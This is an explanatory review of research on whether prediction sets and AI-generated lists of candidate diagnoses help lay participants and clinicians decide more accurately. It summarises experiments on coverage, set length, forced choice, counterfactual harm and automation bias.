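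A hospital doesn't need perfect calibration, though. If it can measure how far the probabilities are from the truth, it can calculate an upper limit on how much worse decisions based on them will be, although one popular measure gives only a loose limit. Bad probabilities are also a problem for prediction sets, which are usually built from the same numbers.

Neither format includes information that only the clinician has. Suppose Patient 2 mentions an exposure that the model has no record of, and that is four times as common in people with B as in others. If the exposure is otherwise unrelated to the model's data, the probability of B rises from 0.21 to about 0.52, and treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who has the probabilities can make this adjustment, at least roughly, but a doctor who has only the set {A, B} has no probability to adjust.

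Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor who already knew exactly how the clinical findings relate to each diagnosis would gain nothing from a set, but that it would make little sense to leave the final decision to doctors if they knew nothing about that relationship. The case for showing sets therefore depends on doctors and the model each having information that the other lacks.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the expert first lists plausible answers, and software then removes unlikely ones and adds any the expert may have missed. The software applies one probability cut-off to the expert's candidates and another to all other labels. For instance, it might keep a diagnosis on the doctor's list if its probability is at least 0.05, but require at least 0.30 to add a new one.

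The designer limits how often the software may delete the true diagnosis when the expert listed it, and how often it may fail to add it when the expert did not. In tests that included text-based medical diagnosis, the combined sets had higher coverage, fewer labels or both, compared with sets from the expert or the AI alone. The method needs past cases in which experts wrote down their own sets, and hospitals don't routinely collect these. Experts may also change what they list once they learn how the software responds, which would break the assumption that past and new cases are exchangeable. Noorani and colleagues offer a second version that adjusts the cut-offs after each case, but this requires the true diagnosis every time.

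### When a set leads to another test

A set with several candidates can be a reason to gather more evidence before choosing a treatment, as in the breast cancer case that called for more HER2 tests. Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this purpose in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*. The system predicts whether a patient with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment, so the labels are outcomes, not diagnoses. When the set contains both outcomes, the system flags the patient as needing further evidence before a treatment decision.

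The study by Yaseen and colleagues had only 27 patients whose response could be assessed. The best model that used only pre-treatment data gave a single answer for 89% of them and flagged the other three by listing both outcomes. The study reports coverage of 78% and 82% against a target of 80%. A set with both outcomes always includes the correct one, so every error was in a patient the system had not flagged.

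More evidence isn't always worth having. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states the usual principle, that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the clinician does. A set alone doesn't show whether that is so. Suppose a test for disease B has these effects:

| | Probability of B before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
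|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Patient 2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

With a treatment threshold of 0.30, the doctor would treat Patient 1 whatever the test result, so the test is wasted. For Patient 2, a positive result would change the decision. Both patients have the same prediction set, so a policy of testing everyone with two candidate diagnoses would test both.

The worst-case rule can amount to such a policy. With the scores that Kiyani and colleagues used for chest X-rays, it recommends additional testing for every possible set with more than one candidate. They gave testing a score of at least 4 for every condition, while in any such set, every other action scores 4 or less for at least one condition. The low rate of missed COVID-19 therefore depended partly on how highly they scored testing.

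### Showing order or probabilities with the set

A designer can restore some of the missing information by ordering the labels. Zhang and colleagues listed the labels in each set in order of the model's confidence, without probabilities. This helps a doctor who has time to consider only one or two candidates, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two patients in the example, because A comes before B for both.

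Showing probabilities would help distinguish the more likely candidates in a set from the less likely ones. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* gives an example for a skin lesion: basal cell carcinoma at 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma at 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis, which is harmless, at 0.13. Doctors may take these numbers at face value, even though raw model probabilities are often overconfident and the coverage guarantee applies to the set, not to each candidate's probability.

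In that study's interviews, the radiologist who objected to percentages suggested verbal grades instead, such as "highly confident" or "uncertain". These are easier to read, but someone has to set the boundaries between them. A boundary at 0.30 would suit the treatment for B but might be useless for a treatment with a threshold of 0.05.

A plain set may still have a psychological advantage. Hullman and colleagues expect that people who tend to round high probabilities up to certainty would vary their decisions more if they saw sets. Someone who treats a 0.75 probability of A as certain might forget about B, but this is harder when both names are on the screen. Hullman and colleagues also suggest letting experts query a set for the outcomes that matter to them. A doctor deciding whether to treat for B could then ask for the probability of B and ignore the rest.

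## Do people decide better with prediction sets?

In the main experiments on this question, lay people recruited online labeled photographs or short texts. Most of the experiments used conformal sets. Participants generally did better with a set than with no help. Whether a set also helped more than a single label or a fixed-length list depended on the set's length and what else was on the screen.

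### More trust, same accuracy

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, divided 30 people into two groups of 15 and asked both to label the same 18 photographs, choosing from 100 categories. One group saw the model's top label, and the other saw a conformal prediction set with a 90% coverage target. Participants rated the usefulness of the advice and their confidence for each photograph, then rated their trust in the model at the end.

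| | Top-1 label | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 5.43 | 6.94 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.21 | 7.88 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 5.87 | 8.00 |

The differences in usefulness and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in confidence was not. Babbar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that prediction sets improve the performance of human-AI teams compared with top-1 labels, but the sets improved the ratings and not accuracy.

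Extra trust should make people more accurate if it leads them to follow good advice more often without also following bad advice. On the six easiest photographs, people with sets were significantly more confident than the others (8.82 against 7.88) but, if anything, slightly less accurate (0.87 against 0.90). A clinician with that extra confidence would be less inclined to ask a colleague or order another test, despite being no less likely to make a mistake. A hospital that chose software by asking staff how much they trusted it could therefore pay for sets that don't make their decisions more accurate.

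The equal accuracy is only weak evidence that sets don't help because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, 15 people per group are too few to detect a modest difference. Babbar and colleagues also hand-picked the photographs. They chose six of the 18 because the top-1 label was wrong but the set contained the right answer. If the top label was right for the other 12, which would match the model's usual accuracy of about 65%, participants saw almost no sets that missed the right answer, whereas a 90% coverage target allows about two misses in 18. Cresswell and colleagues object that this kind of selection invalidates the coverage guarantee. It should also have favoured the sets, so it is surprising that accuracy didn't improve. Seeing so few misses may also have inflated participants' trust in the sets.

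### Sets against top-3 lists

The best evidence in favour of sets comes from the 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues, who registered their main comparisons in advance. They randomly assigned 450 people, in nine groups of 50, to one of three tasks (naming objects, identifying emotions or sorting names) with either no help, a top-3 list or a conformal set. Participants practised on 20 examples and then answered 50 questions, or 100 in the object task, where each photograph appeared for 0.22 seconds. They could choose any label, including one outside the set, and saw the right answer after each question.

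The lists and sets had matched coverage, and the researchers told participants what it was. Neither display ranked its labels or gave probabilities, so the two differed only in how many labels they showed.

| Task | Effect of sets compared with top-3 lists (d) | Effect of sets compared with no help (d) | Accuracy of the model alone | Did people with sets beat the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.5 | 0.8 | 83.3% | Yes |
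| Emotions | 0.4 | 1.0 | 67.2% | No |
| Names | 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.1% | No |

Here d is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. All six differences were statistically significant. In the emotion task, a d of 0.4 corresponded to accuracies of 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists.

Sets improved accuracy most when they were singletons, meaning they contained only one label. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 50 new people longer sets for the emotion task, using the same model and target coverage. The average length rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The longer version produced fewer singletons, which plausibly explains the fall, since people did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same length. However, the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance, and the gap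 of 2.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance, given standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points.

Another follow-up compared the object model with a weaker one that was right only 61.1% of the time. The better model raised accuracy much more for people shown conformal sets than for people shown top-3 lists. A better model produces more conformal sets with only one label, but its top-3 lists still have three.

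People with prediction sets were significantly faster than both other groups on only one of the three tasks, sorting names. The differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance, and on the emotion task the unaided group was fastest on average.

On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was right more often than participants who saw sets. On the emotion task, the gap was about eight percentage points. The sets contained the right emotion about 92% of the time, so in roughly a third of cases participants saw the right answer but chose another. Cresswell and colleagues did not test showing only the top label, so we can't tell from this trial whether participants would have done better with it.

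Participants with sets chose a label from the set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases on the three tasks, within one percentage point of the coverage the researchers had told them to expect (94%, 92% and 98%). This close match doesn't show that their trust was well judged, because they may have chosen outside the set on the wrong occasions. Someone who ignored the set at random 8% of the time would also match a coverage of 92%, but about nine in ten of the sets they ignored would have contained the right answer.

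### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

Zhang and colleagues also preregistered their 2024 experiment, and their results were more mixed. Each of 600 participants labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Participants saw the model's top label, its top 10 labels, a conformal set with a 95% coverage target, or no advice, and could search all the categories. The researchers had added heavy blur, frost or snow to 12 of the photographs, which created a distribution shift because the model's calibration set contained only ordinary photographs.

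Overall, accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top-1 label, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with sets. The differences were larger when the researchers separated the photographs by difficulty for the model and by set length. The figures in brackets show how often each display contained the right label.

| Photographs | Average set length | Accuracy with top-1 | Accuracy with top-10 | Accuracy with sets |
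|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sets reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with top-k displays, and improved it on corrupted ones. The detailed results fit that conclusion only roughly. Sets did worse on easy photographs, corrupted or not. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, the set display had the highest average accuracy, although the margins of error overlapped. When sets for these photographs averaged more than 50 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

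On the hard corrupted photographs, the sets usually contained the right label, which the top-10 lists often did not. They did so by growing very long, which was not guaranteed to happen. Even when the sets usually contained the right label, they didn't always help people choose it. On the photographs with the longest sets, people with no advice were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people with sets and far more often than people with top-10 lists.

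The top-1 and top-10 displays also gave confidence scores, while the sets only listed labels in order. This probably mattered most for the easy photographs, where the top label was always right and people could take a high score as a reason to stop looking. The experiment can't show whether sets did worse on these photographs because they were too long or because they had no scores.

Participants also misjudged how much the advice had helped them. Zhang and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct label and asked people what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 photographs. The average offer was $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for top-1 labels, but the displays had raised earnings by only about $0.98 and $0.86. People overvalued every display by similar amounts. The strong preference for sets in Babbar and colleagues' ratings did not reappear in these offers.

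### Why the results need not conflict

In the Cresswell trial, people chose among 10 or 20 labels, and the sets averaged fewer than 2.5 labels. The Zhang experiment had 1,000 labels, and the average set size ranged from 2.6 to 91 across groups of photographs. A set of two can spare the reader most of the search, but a reader given 91 labels still has to search through them.

The comparisons also differed. Cresswell and colleagues matched coverage and removed all scores, so they tested whether varying the length of a list helps. Zhang and colleagues compared sets with the output software usually shows, including scores, and did not match coverage. People might well decide better with a set than with a plain top-3 list, but worse than with a top-1 label shown with 99% confidence.

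Zhang and colleagues chose their photographs to study difficult cases, so their overall averages don't predict what would happen in routine use. In the larger collection from which they drew their ordinary photographs, about 56% had a set with at most one label. They balanced their selection between shorter and longer sets, which reduced the share of single-label sets, the kind that had helped most in the Cresswell trial.

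In both experiments, accuracy was usually lower when sets were longer, partly because difficult cases get longer sets. Only the small follow-up on emotions changed set length while keeping the task and model the same. Hullman and colleagues warn against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm suits people best.

### Making people choose from the set

Participants in both 2024 experiments could ignore the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when participants can't. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories, such as chair, truck and bear. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give a different label. People on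 their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the model 84.8%.

Accuracy was higher in the strict version, where people had to choose from the set, at every error rate that gave competitive results. The strict version prevents people from wrongly choosing outside a set that contains the right answer, although it also guarantees an error whenever the set omits that answer.

Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs using prediction sets with 95% coverage, and 50 of the sets omit the correct label. The person is allowed to choose a label outside the set, and does so correctly in 20 of those 50 cases. They also choose outside the set in 60 cases where it contained the correct label, and so get those wrong. If they had been required to choose from the set, they would have lost the 20 correct answers but might have gotten 40 of the 60 right, for a net gain of 20.

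Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with counts from the lenient version. It was more common for participants to answer wrongly when the set contained the right answer than to answer correctly when the set left it out. But the count of wrong answers includes cases where participants picked the wrong candidate from within the set, which the strict rule would not have prevented.

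*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, applied the idea to decisions made one after another. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI agent limited which burning squares they could choose at each step, without any coverage guarantee. Players whose choices were limited scored about 30% higher than people playing alone but just over 2% higher than the AI agent, so letting the agent play by itself would have achieved most of the improvement. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extended the forced choice to panels of people, but only in simulations based on recorded answers.

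### When the set rules out a correct answer

A forced choice can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under an assumption about how people choose,

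harm rate = share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set omits the true label.

If the person in the example would have got the same 20 photographs right without a prediction set, the harm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If these were patients instead of photographs, those 20 would have been better off if the doctor had not used the software, even though the doctor's overall accuracy rose.

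The assumption is that anyone who can pick the right label from a long set could also pick it from a shorter set that still contains it. Nobody can check this directly, because it would require seeing what the same person would have done with a different set under the same conditions. Researchers can test a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with shorter sets that contain the right label, and the data from the 2,751 participants supported it except on very easy photographs. But the weaker version gives only an upper and a lower limit for the harm rate, and these are often far apart.

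A hospital could apply the formula to past cases, without a trial of the software, if it had the doctor's unaided diagnosis, the set the model would have returned and the true diagnosis. It could then choose a cut-off that keeps the estimated harm rate below a limit. When Straitouri and colleagues did this with the distorted photographs, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. A harm limit of 1% ruled out the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so missing a melanoma would count the same as confusing two harmless rashes.

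*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, with a simulated expert, in which the set that maximizes accuracy could be unsafe. Three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses the second and third labels with each other, but mistakes each of them for the first 40% of the time. When the first label is correct, the expert can only guess. Choosing from all three, the expert is right 49% of the time. Leaving out the first label, the most probable one, raises accuracy to 60%, the highest any set can achieve. If the labels were diseases, every patient with the most common one would then get a wrong diagnosis, including the 13% of all patients whom the expert would have diagnosed correctly by guessing. A conformal set built from the probabilities could not include the other two labels without the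 first, because it adds labels in order of probability.

Wrong advice can still make people less accurate when they are free to overrule it. In the Zhang experiment, participants could search all 1,000 categories. On hard corrupted photographs where the top-1 label was always wrong, people who saw that label were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people with no advice. The formula for the harm rate doesn't cover this kind of harm, because the harm depends on how persuasive the advice is as well as on which labels are in the set.

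One possible remedy is to make the software less likely to drop an answer the person already has in mind. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the group's earlier method, in which software edits an expert's list once, to a conversation in which the person and the AI exchange lists several times. The user decides what counts as already having the answer, such as listing it once or keeping it for two rounds in a row. As in the earlier method, the software limits how often it drops a correct answer and how often it fails to supply a missing one. In tests, both rates stayed at their targets, and changing the targets changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. However, the human participants solved picture puzzles, and the medical test used a language model in place of a person. The software also still needs the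 correct answer after every case.

### What might carry over to clinicians

None of these experiments tested clinicians making diagnoses, but people's tendency to choose answers shown on the screen is the result most likely to carry over. In the Zhang experiment, 90% of participants with sets took every answer about ordinary photographs from the set, and 48% did so for corrupted ones. For these people, an optional set worked much like a compulsory one. Clinicians may be more willing to disagree with a set because they know far more about their subject than the average participant knows about blurred photographs, but these experiments didn't measure that.

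The close match between stated coverage and how people used the sets is less likely to carry over to clinical practice. Participants in the Cresswell trial saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn within minutes how often the sets left it out. A doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, and would need many cases to notice the difference between 90% and 80% coverage.

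Forced choice would probably work less well in medicine. In the photograph experiments, people and the model used the same picture, and in the Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez experiment the model was more accurate than the people. A clinician has also spoken to the patient and examined them, and may know something that points to a diagnosis outside the set. The more often clinicians are right when the set omits the correct diagnosis, the more correct diagnoses forced choice would block.

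The benefit of short sets depends on whether the model can produce them. The breast cancer model described earlier returned an average of two subtypes out of four, which leaves much of the decision to the doctor. Cresswell and colleagues balanced their test questions so that every label was equally common, which is rarely true of diagnoses in a clinic.

The experiments also scored participants only on whether they chose the right label. Every mistake in the Zhang experiment cost the participant the same 25 cents, and participants could not order tests or start treatments. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts such as doctors but note that these would be expensive. Their own experiment, with lay people paid £9 an hour, cost £7,150.

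## Do clinicians diagnose better when shown several candidates?

In most experiments, clinicians and medical students diagnosed more accurately when shown several candidates that included the true diagnosis. When it was missing, they tended to do slightly worse than people with no list. One experiment used simulated prediction sets, and the others used ordinary candidate lists from a fixed checklist, a history-taking program or a language model. None used prediction sets that a working model had built to reach a target coverage.

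### Cardiologists with simulated sets

The most direct test is *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 62 cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity on which different conditions can look alike. One group received a single diagnosis as advice, and the other a set of possible diagnoses.

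The cardiologists shown prediction sets were significantly more accurate. The advantage was clearest in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67), where d is the effect size measure used in the Cresswell trial. If scores on the complex cases had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a d of 0.53 would be a gain of about eight points. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with 31 doctors in each group and one average score per doctor, the 95% confidence interval around 0.53 would run from just above zero to about one.

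Folgado and colleagues ran a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which participants respond to advice that researchers have prepared in place of a working system. This is a good way to learn how cardiologists react to seeing several diagnoses instead of one. It can't measure how often a real model's sets would omit the true diagnosis, or how long they would be, because the researchers controlled both. If, for example, the single diagnosis was right in 70% of cases and the sets contained the right one in 90%, the cardiologists shown sets would have seen the correct diagnosis more often. The less accurate a real model is, the longer its sets would have to be to reach that 90%. A real model also returns its longest sets in difficult cases, where the simulated sets helped most, and an advantage from seeing two or three plausible candidates might disappear with six.

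Both groups received advice, so comparing them doesn't show how either would have done against cardiologists working alone. The experiment also tested written explanations of the advice, which raised accuracy further (d = 0.62). In *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*, a talk on the same experiment, Carreiro (2024) adds that human experts wrote these explanations, which helped only in the more complex cases. A hospital that buys software with weaker explanations shouldn't expect the same gain.

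### The same cases, with and without the right answer on the list

A prediction set sometimes omits the true diagnosis, and the ECG study doesn't establish what happens then. The cleanest evidence on this comes from an experiment without AI. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a 30-second video, chose from 30 diagnostic tests, read the results and gave a final diagnosis.

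One group of students had no help. Another had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third did the same but also had a checklist of 17 possible causes of breathlessness, in alphabetical order. One version of the checklist included the right diagnosis for patients 1 to 3 but not for patients 4 to 6, and the other did the reverse. Each patient appeared both with and without the right diagnosis on the list, so differences in difficulty between patients can't explain the results. The researchers warned the students that the list might not contain the right diagnosis.

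| | No help | Told to list alternatives | Checklist without the right diagnosis | Checklist with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the student's own list | not asked | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

Telling students to think of alternatives made little difference. Those students wrote down about four diagnoses per patient, as people in earlier studies had done without any instruction. The checklist helped only when it contained the right diagnosis. When it did not, the fall from 49% to 43% could easily be due to chance.

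Students whose checklist omitted the right diagnosis thought of it about as often as students with no checklist, but they seem to have been less willing to choose it. If students' final answers came from their own lists, those who had written down the right diagnosis chose it 84% of the time when the checklist included it, 77% with no checklist, and 65% when the checklist omitted it. Kämmer and colleagues didn't test the difference between the last two figures, so it is only a hint.

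The result for confidence is firmer. Having a checklist raised students' confidence by about ten points, whether or not the right diagnosis was on it, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the final answer was right. Greater confidence was therefore no sign that the list had helped. Similarly, in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues, prediction sets increased lay people's trust but not their accuracy.

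The checklist was cruder than a prediction set because it was the same for every breathless patient and so gave no information about the individual case. It was also much longer than a typical conformal set for a task with few labels. The participants were students, who may have missed diagnoses that a practising doctor would have thought of unaided, and the patients had textbook symptoms.

### A trial in which half the lists were wrong

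*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested a candidate list from real software on 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The software interviews patients before they see a doctor, writes up their history and lists ten possible diagnoses. The physicians read 16 of these write-ups, based on patients whom another hospital had admitted within a day of their visit. Half of the physicians also saw the software's list. They all had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among them.

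The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the true diagnosis in eight of the 16. Accuracy was 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 10 percentage points worse to 12 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm.

This average combines two opposite tendencies. When the list contained the true diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 84% of the time, compared with about 73% of the time for those who didn't see it. When the list omitted the true diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 31% of the time, compared with 39% for those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as among the Berlin students.

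Harada and colleagues counted two kinds of error among physicians who were shown the list. In 15.9% of the cases in which the list contained the true diagnosis, the physician left it out. In 14.8% of all cases, the physician wrote down only wrong diagnoses that were on the list. Researchers often attribute errors of the second kind to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

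But a physician who writes down a wrong diagnosis that is on the list may have thought of it independently. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on the same trial, reports that 70.2% of the diagnoses physicians wrote after seeing the list were on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who never saw it. The list therefore seems to have changed about 15% of the diagnoses of physicians who saw it, and the rest of the overlap would have occurred anyway. The gap was also about 15 points for the eight misleading lists, which contained 56% of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw them.

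The list influenced physicians' first-ranked diagnoses less than their second- and third-ranked ones. It raised the match by 10 percentage points for first-ranked diagnoses, 18 for second-ranked and 19 for third-ranked. The physicians seem to have used the list mostly to add alternatives to a leading diagnosis of their own.

### Lists from a language model

Language models can produce a list of candidate diagnoses from an ordinary written description of a patient. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google had trained further on medical material. They used 302 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic puzzles with confirmed answers. The participants were 20 US internal medicine physicians with an average of 11.5 years of experience.

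Two physicians worked on each case. Each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using internet search and medical reference works, while the other could also use AMIE. The suggested first question for AMIE was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, and physicians could then ask their own questions. Specialists who knew the full case judged the lists. Because both physicians had a second attempt, rereading the case can't explain the difference between their results.

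The physicians who used AMIE had the right diagnosis on about 31% of their lists beforehand and 52% afterward. Those who used only search went from 36% to 44%. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the right diagnosis and 11 lost it. With search, 37 gained it and 12 lost it. These physicians lost a correct diagnosis much less often than they gained one, and no more often with AMIE than with search.

AMIE's advantage over search was much smaller for the diagnosis that physicians put first. That diagnosis was right in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search, compared with 15.9% before any help. As in the Japanese trial, the list broadened the alternatives more than it changed the leading diagnosis. A broader list can still help a patient if the physician tests for the alternatives, but it would do little for one who must be treated immediately for a single condition.

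The lists also got longer, from an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help to 7.6 with AMIE. Some of the improvement could have come from length alone, since a longer list is more likely to include the answer. But the specialists also rated the lists written with AMIE as more appropriate, which they would be unlikely to do if the physicians had just padded them.

The cases were rare and difficult, and someone had already assembled the relevant facts into a clear account, which limits how far the result applies. McDuff and colleagues caution that their findings don't support using such a model for the typical cases doctors see every day.

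### Before or after the doctor has a diagnosis?

Physicians in the AMIE experiment had to commit to their own list of diagnoses before seeing the model's suggestions, while those in the Japanese trial could look at the suggested diagnoses whenever they liked. Most residents and attending physicians there said they formed their own diagnoses before checking the suggestions, whereas most interns looked at the suggestions as soon as they finished reading the case.

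A doctor who considers a case before seeing the list of candidate diagnoses has an independent opinion with which to judge the list, but may cling to it. Seeing the list first may lead the doctor to consider more possibilities, but may also prevent them from ever forming an independent opinion. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 82 difficult endocrinology cases, using PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. For each case, the doctors and PULSE gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives.

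Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then again after reading PULSE's answer. Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer from the start. The doctors who saw it afterwards got the main diagnosis right in 48% to 56% of cases. Among those who had it from the start, the specialists were right in 45% to 60% of cases and the residents in 49% to 62%. By this measure, it made little difference whether doctors saw PULSE's answer before or after making their own diagnosis.

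It seems to have made a large difference to whether the doctors made the same mistakes as the model. PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report convert into these ranges across individual doctors:

| | Doctor saw PULSE's answer afterwards | Doctor had PULSE's answer from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, out of 47 cases PULSE got right | 37 to 43 | 27 to 41 |
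| Doctor right, out of 35 cases PULSE got wrong | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

The model PULSE got 35 cases wrong. Doctors who formed their own opinion before seeing its answer were each right in at most three of those cases. They ended up agreeing with the model almost completely, even though having their own opinion ought to have protected them. Doctors who saw the answer from the start disagreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

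That result is the opposite of what many people would expect, and it may not hold up. The two groups contained different people, only three of the doctors with early access were specialists, and some doctors may be more independent than others. Doctors who see a second opinion after giving their own may also feel invited to correct themselves. The physicians who used AMIE also wrote their own lists first, and McDuff and colleagues found that they tended to stay anchored to those lists. Hospitals have little evidence for choosing between the two orders.

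On the second reading, each of the five specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and all of them corrected more errors than they introduced by giving up a right answer after seeing PULSE's suggestions. This experiment had no equivalent of the search group in the AMIE study, so some of the gain could have come from reading the case twice.

### Do clinicians with a list beat the model alone?

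If a doctor and a model make different mistakes, a doctor who uses the model's list well should do better than either alone. The results from the two language models mostly don't reach that standard.

| Clinicians and measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the list | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists with AMIE, right diagnosis ranked first | 15.9% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Internists with AMIE, right diagnosis among up to ten | 33.6% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
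| Junior specialists with PULSE afterwards, ranked first | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% |
| Junior specialists with PULSE afterwards, among four | 57.6% | 67.1–75.6% | 79.3% |
| Residents with PULSE from the start, ranked first | 23.4% | 48.8–62.2% | 57.3% |
| Residents with PULSE from the start, among four | 30.7% | 72.0–75.6% | 79.3% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest scores of individual doctors. The residents who worked alone were a different group from those who used PULSE. At least one resident and one junior specialist with early access did better than PULSE on the main diagnosis. No other group in the table did better than the model, although every group did much better than doctors working alone. Huang and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people working with AI did not consistently do better than the stronger of the two working alone.

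Physicians using AMIE could have copied all ten of its suggestions and done about as well as the model. But in at least 21 of the 302 cases, AMIE's own list contained the right diagnosis and the physician's final list did not. The physicians' shorter lists don't explain this, because AMIE still scored 59.4% when the researchers cut its list to the same length. In interviews, the physicians said they had discarded suggestions that seemed inaccurate or irrelevant. A hospital would want them to do this, but here they discarded too many correct diagnoses.

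McDuff and colleagues also found that follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The physicians wanted the model to show when its answers were uncertain, which would have affected how much they relied on it. The length of a conformal set is meant to show this uncertainty, which a list of ten diagnoses doesn't, but nobody in these experiments tested whether it would have helped physicians decide when to overrule the model.

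Better models make it harder for a doctor to add anything in a test of this kind. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, and current models are far more capable. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system had diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians, while choosing tests with a lower estimated cost. That comparison doesn't show how well the doctors would have done with the system's suggestions.

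In the PULSE study, one senior specialist working without AI ranked the right diagnosis first in 65.9% of cases. This was higher than the rate for PULSE or any doctor who used it, although the difference from PULSE could be due to chance. The study did not test the senior specialist with the list of candidate diagnoses.

All these comparisons also give the doctor and the model roughly the same written case. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the history is unreliable, while the model depends on someone to write down the findings. A written test leaves out most of what a doctor could add to the model's list, so it probably understates the value of combining the two, though by an unknown amount.

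### Who gains

The least experienced clinicians usually gain the most. Cardiologists with less than ten years of experience benefited most from simulated sets. Residents working with PULSE included the right diagnosis among their four answers in at least 72% of cases, compared with 31% for residents working alone. A candidate helps only if the doctor has not already thought of it, and less experienced doctors think of fewer diagnoses on their own.

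Less experienced clinicians are also easier to mislead. In the Japanese trial, interns gave only wrong diagnoses from the list in 25.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for attending physicians. Only three interns saw the list, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the researchers cite an earlier study that found a rate of 21% among less experienced physicians. Trust in the software may matter too. Physicians who said they trusted it made this kind of error in 19.8% of cases, compared with 8.8% for those who did not trust it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

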